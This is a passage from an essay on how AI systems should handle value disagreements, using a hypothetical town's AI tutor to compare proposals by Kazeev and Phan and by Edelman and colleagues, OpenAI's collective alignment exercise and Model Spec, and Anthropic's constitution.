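They propose a fixed minimum standard instead. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, without sacrificing factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness. If it can't help within those limits, it should refuse. Beyond that standard, it should adapt both its manners and its advice to its users wherever no external test shows that one side is right.

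On this view, both children would hear that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The girl would get a range of reasonable views about leaving the law, since Kazeev and Phan recommend Overton pluralism for legitimate disagreements about values. If the scripture school wanted the tutor to avoid the age of the Earth, Kazeev and Phan's discussion of censorship laws suggests that the tutor could stay silent on the subject and tell pupils that the school had asked it to, but could not give them a false figure.

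Critics say that the floor itself reflects somebody's values. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, honesty against the system's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This reply would not satisfy Leibo and colleagues, who think that supposedly neutral principles always bring in the assumptions of a particular tradition.

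The reply is convincing about what counts as accurate, since the age of the Earth doesn't depend on what a community cares about most. But putting accuracy ahead of, say, harmony between a child and her parents is still a value judgment, though a school has better reason than most institutions to make it.

Another problem with using competence as the floor is that it settles too little. Kazeev and Phan accept that people could grade educational advice by pupils' later earnings, their autonomy or civic cohesion, and that choosing among these is a legitimate matter of values when the goal is contested. The town's dispute is largely about that choice. The floor may not even exclude the practices Kazeev and Phan object to. Parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a chatbot could advise them on it there without saying anything false. Kazeev and Phan can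 point out that hitting harms children's health, but then they have chosen health as the result that counts. Nearly everyone would agree with them, but this is a moral choice that they did not derive from an external test.

The people who write the minimum standards for AI systems and the tests for them would hold the deciding power. Kazeev and Phan say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern these standards in practice. They want developers to publish each version and explain the reasons for it, so that the communities it affects can challenge it.

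### Recording why people want things

An AI tutor might serve a town better if it knew why parents objected to a lesson. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions both lose this kind of information. A social media user may want closer friendships, but the platform counts daily users, advertisers count views and investors look at quarterly revenue. Schools similarly focus on test scores, so voters debate how to raise scores instead of what kind of citizens they want. An AI system that perfectly obeyed such an institution would still serve people badly, so Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions together.

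The data developers usually collect from raters can show which lesson a father prefers, but not why. Written guidelines can give reasons, but the AI model still has to interpret the wording. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would record how a person's values support one another and distinguish lasting values from cravings, fads and social pressure.

Suppose a devout father rejects a unit on evolution. If the tutor's designers learn that he wants his son to look at living things with reverence, they may find a way to teach the same biology without discouraging that reverence. Some of the town's quarrels would probably shrink once people knew what the others valued.

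The larger quarrel would remain, because each side already knows the other's reasons. They also disagree about what counts as a real value and what is social pressure. If the girl says she loves the law, many in the majority will suspect her upbringing. If she says she wants to leave, the devout will blame films and her new friends. Edelman and colleagues say their approach limits what can count as a value but leaves open which values anyone should hold. But in her case, a designer who decided which wish counted as a value would come close to deciding how she should live, and would have more power than someone who only counts votes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

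### Asking the public

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how it wants its models to behave, and it has tried asking people directly what they want. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with around 1,000 people, which was fuller than the earlier pilot studies with a similar number. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to which people might want different responses, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices.

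A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to propose amendments, some written by a researcher and some by an AI model. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included revisions to its guidelines on political content.

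People who live with a system's default behaviour have a good claim to a say in it. A thousand outsiders will also notice problems that a company's staff miss. But these participants could only advise. OpenAI did not go back and ask them whether the amendments reflected their views, and changes to the highest-authority rules were the least likely to pass. The 80 per cent figure may also be too favourable, because the model that applied the Spec had been trained on human preference data.

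The main drawback for the town is that OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to later research. If the council surveyed parents about the tutor, it would have to decide what to do when the two groups gave opposite answers. A majority vote would give secular parents the tutor they wanted, while requiring support from both groups would give each a veto.

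In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and written constitutions all fail to justify an AI system's controversial moral judgments. None of these methods gives people enough reason to believe the judgments or makes them politically legitimate. This is a serious objection to a tutor that tells the girl whether leaving would be wrong. It matters less if the tutor explains what people on each side believe, because explaining requires less authority than giving a verdict.

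### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the authority

OpenAI's current approach combines several of these ideas. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that customers cannot override, mostly against contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. Everything else is a default that customers can change. When instructions conflict, the model should follow a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI first, then the developers who build products on the model, and then users. OpenAI does not want its models to judge for themselves which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

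OpenAI also writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules that an earlier version of the Model Spec had for such questions, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

OpenAI's hard rules set a floor, but a different one from Kazeev and Phan's. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. If a scripture school openly told the tutor to teach that the Earth is younger than the evidence shows, the tutor might therefore comply, whereas Kazeev and Phan would not allow it to present that as fact.

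Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to Gabriel's proposal. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, though it should state clear facts plainly even when some people dislike them. Anthropic lets businesses that use Claude adjust many of Claude's defaults. But Gabriel wanted the principles to come from a fair process, and Anthropic wrote Claude's principles itself.

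Both companies therefore leave much to whoever sets up the tutor. If the council set it up, the council would be the developer in OpenAI's chain of command, and its instructions would normally outrank a pupil's. If it passed that role to each school, the scripture school could choose which viewpoint the tutor answered the girl's question from. She could ask the tutor for another view, but the school might have told it not to give one. OpenAI has extra safeguards for users under 18, but it writes those too.
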